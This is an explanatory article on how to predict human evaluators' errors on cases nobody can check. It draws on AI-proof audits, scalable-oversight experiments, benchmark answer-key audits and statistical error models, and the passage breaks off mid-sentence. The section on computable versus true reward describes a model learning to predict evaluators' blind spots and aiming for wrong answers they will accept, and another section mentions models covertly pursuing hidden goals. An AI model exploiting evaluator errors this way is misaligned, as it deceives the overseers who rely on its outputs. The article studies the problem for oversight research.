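# Predicting human evaluation errors in cases that humans cannot check

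## What human evaluation error is and where it can be measured

A human evaluation error is a wrong verdict by a person judging work such as an answer, a proof, computer code or the output of an AI model. Researchers can count these errors when they can establish the right verdict by other means, such as a longer study of the case, a later experiment or a proof that a computer has checked. When nobody can establish the right verdict, researchers have to predict the errors from those already counted. How well such predictions hold is an open problem. It matters most in AI safety, because developers use human verdicts to train and approve AI models, and these models produce more and more work that people cannot check directly.

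A small example comes from February 2026. A group of mathematicians had published First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems for testing AI models, and withheld the solutions. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and posted the attempts on 14 February. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that the company had at first believed its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct. After the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians, the company now believed the same proof was incorrect.

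A proof could be ten times as long, rely on concepts that no mathematician has met before, and have no version that a computer could check. A reader might still form an opinion of it, but nobody could tell whether the opinion was right, and no second group could overturn it a week later.

### Verdicts and reference answers

OpenAI's first belief about problem 2 was a quick judgement, the verdict an evaluator gives under ordinary limits of time, information and help. A quick judgement of a research proof may still take an afternoon. A careful judgement is the verdict people reach with more time, expertise, discussion or tools. Careful judgements are useful here because they can expose errors in quick ones.

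*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) applied careful judgement on a larger scale, with at least two expert referees for each of 39 proofs from four AI systems. One proof, on a problem about randomly driven differential equations, was presented as complete. All three of its referees recommended rejection because its decisive step cited a known result as holding everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere" (outside a set of measure zero). The organisers remarked that a non-expert would have trouble pinpointing this error, and a competent reader from a neighbouring field could plausibly have passed the proof. Careful judges also disagree and make mistakes, so their judgement does not automatically settle what is true. The referees of another submission, for example, debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions.

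Counting errors requires a reference answer, which is whatever the people doing the counting treat as correct. It may be a careful judgement or a later outcome. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an aether, but the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. The reference answer may also be a proof in a language such as Lean, in which a computer program checks every logical step.

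The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two examples from July 2026 in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. Buzzard had two AI models write an exposition of a piece of algebra and read it without noticing anything wrong. Another AI tool then produced an explicit counterexample to one of its claims, and Buzzard looked again and saw that the claim was false. Days later, a colleague sent him a 12-page AI-written document with a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Buzzard declined to read it and asked for a Lean version, and he received one of 1,076 lines within four hours. In under five minutes, he confirmed that the theorem used only standard definitions and stated what it was supposed to, and that the proof compiled.

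Those five minutes still involve some human judgement, because a compiled proof establishes only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. A person has to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) distinguishes more generally between what an AI-generated argument, a readable manuscript and a formal certificate each establish. Machine-checked proofs still make good reference answers, because reading a statement takes far less work than reading its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object that a theorem becomes credible only when people read it, criticise it and absorb it into their work, and that automated proofs cut off from this process are dead artefacts. Their objection concerns the purpose of mathematics. To tell whether an evaluator wrongly accepted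 a claim, we only need to know whether the claim is true, and the compiled proof establishes that.

A case is checkable if people can obtain a trustworthy reference answer for it, and uncheckable if they cannot, however long they deliberate. Two other properties can be mistaken for uncheckability.

Some outputs are too long for a person to check. In June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI steered a model to a complete Lean proof of a counterexample to a problem of Paul Erdős. The model wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks, more than anyone would reasonably read, but a computer can still check the proof.

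The other reason a case goes unchecked is neglect. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems and withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results. Many of the others were unchecked only because nobody had read them yet. DeMillo and Lipton fear that human attention is too scarce to check such proofs, and they may be right, but a proof still counts as checkable if an expert could check it in a month.

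Better candidates for uncheckable cases come from outside mathematics. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its main example is estimating, from a large body of overlapping research, the probability that the next AI model is covertly pursuing a goal of its own. No compiler can check that estimate, and nobody can safely test it by deploying the model and watching what it does. Bowkis and colleagues add that future safety arguments may rest on concepts humans cannot follow. Such arguments would be like the imaginary proof above, except that a wrong verdict could be catastrophic.

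### The question, stated exactly

Let *x* be a case, such as one proof or one answer, and let *e*(*x*) be the probability that a quick judgement of *x* is wrong. This probability is taken over a pool of evaluators and the occasions on which they might judge *x*, so it depends on who the evaluators are and on the conditions they work under, such as how much time they have.

For a checkable case, we can estimate *e*(*x*) by counting errors. If 20 evaluators judge *x* and 6 of them contradict the reference answer, the estimate is 6/20, or 0.3. For an uncheckable case, the same 20 people can give the same 20 verdicts, but we can't count the errors because nobody knows which verdicts are wrong. The question is what we can infer about *e*(*x*) on uncheckable cases from the estimates on checkable ones.

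This presupposes that an uncheckable case has a right answer, even though nobody can determine it, so *e*(*x*) has no meaning for matters of pure taste. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same assumption in its research agenda on human supervision. AISI's *Cognitive Science* supposes that an AI model's outputs have a quality that is knowable in theory, even if people cannot immediately discern it.

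The size of *e*(*x*) also determines whether asking more people helps. If *e*(*x*) is 0.3 and evaluators err independently, a majority vote of eleven is wrong about 8% of the time, and a larger panel is wrong less often. This is random error, which varies from one judgement to the next and averages out over many judges. Suppose instead that most readers never look at the part of *x* that contains the flaw, so that *e*(*x*) is 0.7. The majority of eleven is then wrong about 92% of the time, and a larger panel is wrong *more* often. This is systematic error, which goes in the same direction across judges or occasions, so averaging does not remove it. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because evaluators share training, habits and blind spots. To that extent, a panel of eleven is equivalent to fewer than eleven independent evaluators.

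Systematic error can also appear across many cases, as a tendency to err in one direction. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared an AI judge's verdicts on the work of AI agents with human labels for 120 episodes, weighted to represent 2,160. The judge erred mostly by passing work it should have failed. Testing a machine against human reference answers reverses the usual roles, but the same method applies to human evaluators, because any disagreement with a reference answer can be counted as an error in a particular direction. The human annotators found it hard to judge whether an agent had complied with policy, so their reference answers on that question deserve less trust.

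Even among checkable cases of one type, *e*(*x*) can vary considerably. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including wrong ratings that the researchers had planted. Planting errors provides a reference answer because the researchers know where the errors are. The experts missed 71% of the planted errors that were off by two points, 59% of those off by three and 45% of those off by four. Extending this trend to one-point errors would mean predicting *e*(*x*) outside the measured cases, on the assumption that the trend continues.

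### Rate, kind and identity

"Do the errors carry over?" is really three questions, and the answers can differ.

In an invented example, evaluators read 100 flawed proofs and accept 10 of them. Their false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that they accept as right, is 10%. Each of the 10 proofs cites a paper for a claim the paper does not contain, and the evaluators accept it because they trust the citation. Their error can be described by its rate (10%), its kind (misplaced trust in citations), and which cases they misjudged (these 10 proofs).

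Suppose the evaluators then get a harder batch. They might again accept 10%, but this time because they lost track of long calculations. The error rate would be the same, but the errors would be of a different kind, and checking citations in response to the first batch would not prevent them. Or the evaluators might trust citations as much as before, while half of the new proofs depend on bad ones. They would then make the same kind of error much more often.

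*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* gives an example of how the kind of error an evaluator makes can be more stable than the error's rate. Besides the AI judge, the study tested a simpler evaluator that checked whether an agent had changed stored data when the task called for it. This evaluator missed 29 episodes. In 25 of them, the agent had made a required change but with the wrong content or at the wrong time, which this kind of check cannot detect. The evaluator would miss the same kind of failure on a new set of tasks, but how often it did so would depend on how often agents failed in that way.

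Human evaluators are less regular than a mechanical check, and nobody can work out their blind spots from a specification. Even so, it matters whether a prediction gives the rate of their errors, the kind, or which verdicts are wrong, because each has a different use. The rate is enough to decide how far to trust a batch of verdicts on average. Repairing the evaluation requires knowing what kind of errors occur. Identifying individual errors is the most demanding, because it requires saying which particular verdicts are probably wrong.

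### Why AI developers need an answer

People judge AI models at two points in development. During training, they compare or grade a model's outputs, and developers turn those judgements into the training signal. Before release, they weigh the evidence about the finished model and decide whether to approve it. AISI lists several sources of systematic error in the training signal, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. It also assumes that the model knows more about the task than its raters do. Giving raters more time to reflect might help, but it would produce fewer judgements to train on, and AISI treats whether the trade-off is worthwhile as an open question.

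Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) describes the problem in terms of two rewards. *R* is the reward that developers can compute, which might reflect which answers human annotators judge to be correct. *R*\* is the true reward, which reflects which answers are correct, and nobody has access to it on hard tasks. *R* has systematic errors relative to *R*\*. Anthropic compares the model to a student taking tests written by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to write answers that get high marks while knowing that they are flawed.

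For simple right-or-wrong verdicts this connects directly to *e*(*x*). Let *R*(*x*) be 1 if the evaluator accepts answer *x* and 0 if not, and let *R*\*(*x*) be 1 if *x* is in fact correct and 0 if not. Then

*e*(*x*) = P( *R*(*x*) ≠ *R*\*(*x*) ).

The difference *R* − *R*\* is 0 when the evaluator is right, −1 when the evaluator rejects a correct answer, and +1 when the evaluator accepts a wrong one. Training on *R* rewards an accepted wrong answer as much as an accepted correct one. Anthropic acknowledges that the gap between *R* and *R*\* may in some cases not matter for training. The gap becomes dangerous when the model is capable enough to predict it, because the model can then aim for wrong answers that evaluators will accept. Such a model has learned which cases evaluators misjudge, or a useful part of them, and may be better than its overseers at predicting their errors.

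A second difficulty is that evaluators learned to spot mistakes mostly by reading other people's work, and AI models make different mistakes. Mohammed Abouzaid of the First Proof team told Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that the first batch had been hard to check partly because the models made mistakes that no human who understood the vocabulary would make. Howlett describes crucial errors deep inside tedious calculations, and citations that state real results more strongly than the literature supports. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. Evaluators' error rate on human-written work may therefore poorly predict their error rate on AI-written work of the same apparent difficulty, even when humans can check that work.

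The central obstacle is that we cannot directly measure how well performance generalises to a task if we cannot evaluate performance on that task. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about AI models that train on easier substitutes for the real task, but it also applies to predictions about human evaluators.

No standard procedure exists for predicting human evaluation errors in cases that humans cannot check, but work on AI oversight, machine learning, statistics and the psychology of judgement suggests roughly five steps. The first is to find errors by comparing quick judgements with careful judgements or other reference answers. The second is to describe those errors with an error model, a rule that gives the probability or kind of an evaluator's error from features of the case. The third is to extend the model to harder cases, which requires a measure of difficulty and a decision about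 whether "hard" means hard for the evaluator or hard for the AI. The fourth is to test the extended model on cases that are harder than those used to build it but have known answers. Experiments that train AI models on easy cases or flawed labels offer related evidence. The fifth is to allow for what no test can show, including the chance that uncheckable cases differ from all others in whatever makes them uncheckable, and that the AI system under evaluation changes in response to the people judging it. If the prediction fails at that point, it may still be possible to put an upper limit on the errors.

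## Finding errors by careful deliberation, and what can stand in for the truth

The simplest way to find errors in quick judgements is to have people judge the same cases again, carefully, and compare the verdicts. If two verdicts on a yes-or-no question differ, exactly one of them is wrong, but the comparison misses cases where both are wrong.

### Errors that two judgements share

As an invented example, suppose evaluators judge 100 moderately difficult cases and 100 harder ones, and that only we know all the right answers.

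| | Moderate cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement wrong | 20 | 40 |
| Careful judgement wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 28 |
| Only quick judgement wrong | 12 | 12 |
| Only careful judgement wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Disagreements | 14 | 14 |

A researcher who uses the careful judgements as reference answers counts 14 errors in each batch, but the true number is 20 in the moderate batch and 40 in the harder one. The researcher would wrongly conclude that evaluators judge the harder cases just as well.

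If quick judgement makes *q* errors, careful judgement makes *c*, and they share *s* of them, the number of disagreements is

*d* = (*q* − *s*) + (*c* − *s*) = *q* + *c* − 2*s*.

The measured error is too low whenever *s* is more than half of *c*. If the two judgements erred independently, they would share 2 errors in the moderate batch and 12 in the harder one, and the number of disagreements would rise from 26 in the first to 46 in the second. These disagreements overstate the errors of quick judgement, but they increase when the true error does. A fairly inaccurate reference answer can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one that fails on the same cases as the evaluators. Statistical models can estimate judges' error rates without a reference answer, but they also require an assumption about how many errors the judges share.

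A partial remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements. Each batch has 86 agreements, of which 8 are wrong in the moderate batch and 28 in the harder one. A sample of 20 would contain about two wrong verdicts in the moderate batch and six or seven in the harder one. But the recheck needs a source of answers that doesn't share the same errors, and the candidates differ in which errors they tend to catch.

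| Source of reference answers | Errors it tends to expose | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Slips, skipped steps, unchecked citations | Misconceptions, and beliefs formed on first reading |
| Experts | Errors that take specialist knowledge to see | Errors common to the whole field |
| Structured discussion | Flaws that one participant can see and explain | Flaws that nobody sees or can put into words |
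| AI assistance | Errors buried in long or tedious material | Errors that the assistant also makes, perhaps because it resembles the model under evaluation |
| Later outcomes | Mistakes that everyone shared | Errors in cases whose outcome nobody observes |
| Experiments and tests | Claims that fail under the conditions tried | Failures under other conditions |
| Machine-checked proofs | Any invalid step in a formal proof | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |

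### Sandwiching, and what twenty more minutes can do

Several experiments on time and AI assistance build on a design called sandwiching, which the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model does better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers with help from the model but not from experts, who mark the results only at the end. The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any human, except that experts can still check their answers.

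In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early, simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants chatted with a now-obsolete language model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams, and others were about a 5,000-word story that participants had five minutes to consult.

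| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

These results were hopeful, but Bowman and colleagues were cautious about them. They had left out the best of the five participants in each group, who did better unaided than the model did. They had also shown participants the right answer after each question, which is impossible when nobody can check the answer. Some errors remained even after participants had talked with the model and their votes had been pooled. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the combined vote of four people reached the maximum confidence of 99%, yet only 81% of those answers were right, leaving about 16 wrong answers that the group was nearly certain of. All four people had consulted the same model, so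 their errors were probably far from independent.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and questioned how the people had helped. On the exam questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and those who ended up wrong had sent 5.6. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the model exposed its mistakes, one might expect the opposite pattern, which the story questions did not show either. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered when they already knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. That combines people's knowledge with the model's without anyone detecting an error, and the benefit shrinks as models' knowledge grows. But harder questions could also lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the reanalysis weakens the case that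 people caught errors by questioning the model without refuting it.

The same researchers then ran two experiments with questions on subjects that participants were unlikely to know anything about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. The model answered exactly three quarters of the questions correctly, but participants knew only that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

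In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. They gave a first guess, talked to the model for as long as they liked, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model every time. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, although in an exploratory analysis they did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

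The second experiment is closer to what most people mean by careful judgement. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants stated how likely they thought each answer was, read the model's answer with its reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of research questions that the model wrote to help people check its answer. The group with the list scored 73%, and the group without it scored 74%.

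During those 20 minutes, participants on average became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the later wave, in which each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true claims, and a participant who confirms some of them may come to trust the conclusion as well.

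A researcher who used the verdicts given after 20 minutes as reference answers for the earlier ones would have missed many of these errors, because they appear in both. Extra time alone does not make a second judgement independent of the first. Ten further participants did the same research without seeing the model's answers. They also averaged 73%, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores were much closer together among people who had seen the model's answers, as one would expect if many of them were accepting the same answers. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the comparison supports hiding the first verdict from the people who provide the reference answers, which is an easy precaution.

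### When experts disagree with each other

Experts miss errors too, although they know more than these participants did. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five collections of questions with long worked solutions, some correct and some flawed, and records where or how most of the flawed ones go wrong. In the surgical part of one collection, two medically qualified reviewers read 2,383 sentences of AI-written argument. Both objected to 598 of them, and only one objected to another 479. A researcher who relied on either reviewer alone would have had a noticeably different list of errors.

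Another collection has 319 medical exam questions. Two clinicians answered each question and assessed an AI model's answer to it. They could look things up, and they reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the official key. The clinicians or the key may have been wrong, or British doctors may have applied British standards to American questions. The researchers set those 97 aside. On the remaining 222, individual clinicians accepted 56% of the flawed AI answers and rejected 8% of the correct ones. That false acceptance rate is alarming given how long the clinicians spent, but the researchers had selected most of the questions because the model's answer contradicted the key, so they were not typical.

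Programmers did far better, correctly judging whether a piece of code solved a problem 98% of the time. They could run the code, and anyone who called it wrong had to supply an input on which it failed. Such an input proves the code wrong, whatever anyone believed beforehand. Code that passes every test may still fail on an input that nobody tried.

People who can tell that something is wrong may still misidentify the flaw. Programmers read explanations of why code did or did not work, and correctly judged whether the conclusion was right for 92% of them. When the conclusion was wrong, they named the same flaw as the reference annotation only 60% of the time. When the conclusion was right but the reasoning was faulty, they did so 26% of the time. Some of these mismatches are probably different descriptions of the same flaw. Still, an error model that predicts the kind of error needs better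 reference answers than one that predicts only the error rate.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, offers an explanation of why experts are reliable in some fields and not in others. Kahneman was known for documenting the failures of intuitive judgement and Klein for studying its successes among people such as firefighters. They agreed that expert intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough that visible cues predict what will happen, and if the expert has had a good chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They gave stock picking and long-term political forecasting as examples of fields that do not meet these conditions. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

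Careful judgement is more than intuition, but it relies on intuition to decide which steps to recheck. How much feedback experts get on their judgements varies by field. A programmer who misreads code often finds out within seconds, a clinician learns how some patients fared but loses track of others, and the referee of a mathematical paper may never hear about an error they missed. Nobody gets feedback on cases that can't be checked, so any skill experts bring to them must come from practice on other tasks.

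When feedback does arrive, it is often a later outcome, which can expose a mistake that a whole profession shared. But outcomes are observed only for some cases. A bank learns whether the borrowers it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have. If an AI developer withholds a model because evaluators judged it unsafe, nobody observes how the model would have behaved after release. Such outcomes reveal false acceptances but not false rejections. Luck also affects outcomes, so a well-judged loan can go bad.

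Discussion is another way to improve the judgments of fallible people. In AI debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Recchia and colleagues recount in *Confirmation bias* that judges in earlier experiments did better with a debate than with a single AI adviser that researchers had assigned to the wrong side half the time. In 2025 they knew of no published test in which any such method helped human judges more than a modern AI adviser free to choose its own side. *FindTheFlaws* adds that, on hard questions, a model may identify the right answer from many faint patterns that it cannot put into words. If a wrong answer is easier to defend, training models to win debates could favour that answer.

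### Answer keys under audit

Researchers who count errors usually use the answer key of an existing benchmark, a standard set of test questions, instead of collecting new careful judgements. Benchmark makers rarely revise these answers after release, and others copy them into later benchmarks, errors included, according to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026). Audits from 2025 and 2026 have found some widely used keys to be surprisingly inaccurate.

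Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent errors by AI models on six physics benchmarks. Only 19 were real errors. In 194 cases the question or its reference answer was defective, and in the other 95 the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer. One grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6*P*/18. Of the 308 apparent errors, 98 were on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that specialists wrote to be extremely hard, and only 8 of those were real. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of that exam's answers in chemistry and biology were probably wrong.

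On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions on which the model had failed every attempt. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but it misses errors in the answer key that the model also makes, because those questions count as solved and nobody checks them. On a fifth benchmark, about condensed matter, the physicists checked all 50 questions regardless of the model's answers. They repaired 29 and discarded one, often because the wording left out an assumption.

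*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several of them wrong. After going back to the experts who had supplied the problems, the researchers found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Each corrected solution matched Astra's, which brought the model's score to 49 out of 50.

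The researchers again checked these answers because of a disagreement, but agreement is better evidence here than in a yes-or-no test. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so an expert and an AI agent working separately are unlikely to reach the same wrong one by chance. They could still do so by using the same faulty formula from the literature. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to solve their problems, so their solutions were not fully independent of the agent's.

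Shared errors can also make agreement with an answer key misleading. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a benchmark in which models sort scanned pages into categories such as letters and invoices. About 10.5% of its labels are wrong. A model that scores 98.8% disagrees with the key on only 1.2% of pages, so it must be reproducing most of the wrong labels. A check on the key can share the key's errors too. The auditors in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traced errors that appeared both in the procedure that generated the reference answers and in the one that replayed it.

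Answer keys can also get worse as cases get harder. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) studied ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because people have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice. According to one of these relabellings, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. For 1,892 images, none of Guo's 66 main image classifiers gave the original label, and 61% of those images are mislabelled. These figures imply that the group includes about one in five of all mislabelled images, compared with about one in sixty of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the 1,892 were correctly labelled images of a single object, which is what someone looking for hard cases would want.

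Guo tested machines, but the selection effect would be the same with human evaluators. Anyone who picks the cases that most people fail, to study errors at high difficulty, will also pick cases with faulty reference answers, so the measured error will rise partly because those answers are wrong. The shared errors in the invented example create a bias in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. Relabelling doesn't fully settle the truth either, since ImageNet's two relabellings agree for only 86% of images on whether the original label is right.

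Since people can't recheck every label, auditors increasingly use AI models to flag suspicious ones for human review. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes one such procedure for labels that record which meaning of a word a sentence uses, and suggests also reviewing a random sample of unflagged items. For predicting human errors, that sample may matter more than the flagged items, because the model would not flag errors it shares with the human labelers.

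### Machine-checked proofs as a test of referees

In mathematics, a reference answer can now be more reliable than any careful human judgement. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of how mathematicians have checked proofs, reports that the proof checker Lean accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof was by a mathematician working with an AI model, and Lean accepted it before any human had written it out.

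Such proofs allow direct tests of human referees. Researchers could give the same mathematical claims to referees working under ordinary conditions and to a panel of experts with a month to deliberate, and compare both sets of verdicts with Lean's results. They could then observe every row of the table in the invented example, including the number of cases in which both human judgements are wrong, and see whether that number grows with difficulty. They could also include arguments that the panel can't judge reliably, because the reference answer would not depend on the panel.

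The test would need some care, because a true theorem can have a bad proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* describes how its author, on a reviewer's advice, rebuilt the argument of a sixty-page manuscript in Lean. Large parts of it passed, but the conclusion depended on a condition that the manuscript never proved, so Lean confirmed only that the theorem holds *if* the condition does. A referee who rejected that manuscript would have been right even if someone later proved the theorem by another route. Researchers must therefore either ask referees only whether the claim is true, or formalise each written proof closely enough to see where it fails.

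A fair test also needs false claims. If a test used only the Lean-certified results in OpenAI's October release, the only mistake evaluators could make about a claim's truth would be to reject it. The test couldn't measure how often they accept false claims, which matters more for safety. Researchers could add claims that someone has refuted in Lean, as happened with Grothendieck's question. They could also remove a necessary condition from a true theorem and have Lean check a counterexample to the altered version. Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones, so it would be best to include both.

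People would still have to check that the formal statements say what was intended, as with any formal proof. *PaperFormalizer* (2026), a system that helps mathematicians translate their papers into Lean, asks the author to clarify any statement that can be read in more than one way. The sample would also be uneven, since people and AI models formalise some kinds of mathematics more often than others.

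The method should work in pure mathematics and theoretical computer science, and for software that has a precise specification. In theoretical physics it could check what follows from a set of equations, but not whether those equations describe the world. Medicine, law and most judgements about AI safety have no formal statement to check. Studies of mathematical referees could measure how often people lose track of a long argument, or how often a second careful reading repeats the mistake of the first. But Lean cannot be used to test whether the same rates hold for someone estimating the chance that an AI model has a hidden goal.

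## Describing the errors with a model

A list of errors describes only the cases that someone has checked. Researchers need an error model to draw conclusions about other cases. The simplest model consists of two error rates. Other models let the chance of error vary from case to case or explain why an evaluator makes mistakes, but they require stronger assumptions or data that are harder to get.

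| Error model | Main assumption | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error rates | The rates stay the same from one batch of cases to the next | Verdicts on a sample of checkable cases |
| Latent-class model | Judges err independently of each other | Several verdicts per case, but no reference answers |
| Item response model | One scale of difficulty applies to all evaluators | Many evaluators' verdicts on the same checkable cases |
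| Belief model | Someone knows what the evaluator noticed and missed | The evaluator's scores and a description of their beliefs |

### Constant error rates

Suppose evaluators accept 80% of a batch of answers. Earlier checks showed that they accept 95% of right answers (their true acceptance rate) and 30% of wrong ones (their false acceptance rate). If *s* is the share of answers in the batch that are right, then

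0.80 = 0.95*s* + 0.30(1 − *s*).

Solving for *s* gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (accepted share − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

= (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) ≈ 0.77.

In a batch of 1,000, about 769 answers would be right and 231 wrong. The evaluators would have accepted 731 of the right answers and 69 of the wrong ones.

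The correction is accurate only if the two rates hold for the new batch. If the new batch is harder and evaluators accept 70% of its wrong answers, an accepted share of 80% means that only 40% of the answers are right. Researchers can tell from the accepted share that the original rates no longer hold only if it falls below 30% or above 95%, which is impossible with those rates. A smaller gap between the rates also makes the estimate more sensitive to errors in the accepted share. If sampling error puts the accepted share off by 2 percentage points, the estimate of the true share is off by 3 points in the original batch and by 8 in the harder one.

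*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this correction with a newer method, prediction-powered inference. Chen and colleagues study AI judges and treat human labels as the truth, but the same mathematics applies when human evaluators are compared with reference answers. The newer method measures how far the accepted share exceeds the true share in a labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the accepted share in the full batch. Chen and colleagues prove that it gives more precise estimates in large samples.

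Their proof assumes that the labelled sample is a random part of the batch, which is impossible when the batch consists of uncheckable cases. If the labelled sample comes from easier cases, the older Rogan–Gladen formula can do better. In the example above, evaluators accept about 3 percentage points too many answers (80% instead of 77%). Suppose their error rates stay the same in another batch, but only 40% of its answers are right. Evaluators would accept 56% of this batch. Subtracting 3 points gives an estimate of 53%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 40%. Both methods fail if the error rates change, as they may when evaluators start judging a new AI model.

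### Estimating error rates from agreement

A latent-class model estimates judges' error rates without reference answers. It treats the truth about each case as a hidden ("latent") variable and infers it, together with the error rates, from the judges' verdicts. Dawid and Skene introduced the best-known version in 1979.

A simplified version with three judges shows how this is possible. Let *a*₁ be the probability that judge 1 is right about any given case, and *a*₂ the same for judge 2. If their errors are independent, the two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

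P(agree) = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂),

which we can rearrange as

2P(agree) − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1).

Three judges form three pairs, so there are three equations for three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees on 68% of cases, each judge is right 80% of the time. But judges who are each right only 20% of the time would agree just as often, so the equations have a second solution, and researchers have to assume that the judges are better than chance.

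Now suppose the judges also share a blind spot. On 10% of cases all three make the same mistake, perhaps because they trust the same bad citation, and on the rest they err independently 20% of the time, as before. This raises each judge's overall error rate from 20% to 28%. But it also makes each pair agree more often, on 71% of cases, so the model's estimate of the error rate falls from 20% to 17%.

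*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) measured this effect with AI judges. Seven models each gave ten verdicts on whether an answer to a question matched the reference answer. The paper tested each model on two sets of questions with three prompts, which made 42 combinations, and checked the estimates against human labels. The standard latent-class model underestimated the total error rate in all 42. About 40 of its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate should have contained the value from the human labels, but none did.

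The cause was correlation between verdicts on the same item. If the correlation is *ρ*, then *N* verdicts carry as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, ten verdicts are worth 1.4 independent verdicts, and a thousand are worth hardly more. On the easier set of questions, ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. Asking one AI model ten times is more like asking one person ten times than like asking ten people, so a human panel should do better than this, even though its members' errors are not fully independent either.

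Zhang and Martinez improved the estimates by adding the correlation to the model as an unknown. On the easier questions, the new intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the right value in 19 of 21 combinations. They were also twelve times as wide as before, and on average covered about half of the range from 0 to 1. The new intervals reflect the uncertainty better, but they are too wide to show whether evaluators accept a quarter of wrong answers or three quarters.

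The result most relevant to uncheckable cases came from the harder questions, where all seven judge models accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones when they had no reference answer. The latent-class model assumes the opposite, so it ranked right answers below wrong ones more often than chance would. The verdicts alone could not have revealed this. Labeling a tenth of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 27 percentage points to 4, although the way the researchers chose those items made the improvement look somewhat larger than usual. Even with the labels, the model ranked individual answers worse than chance, so a few reference answers can correct an estimated rate without showing which verdicts are wrong.

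### Error that depends on difficulty

Evaluators do not have the same chance of error on every case. Item response models, which come from educational testing, give each evaluator a skill *θ* and each case a difficulty *b*, and set

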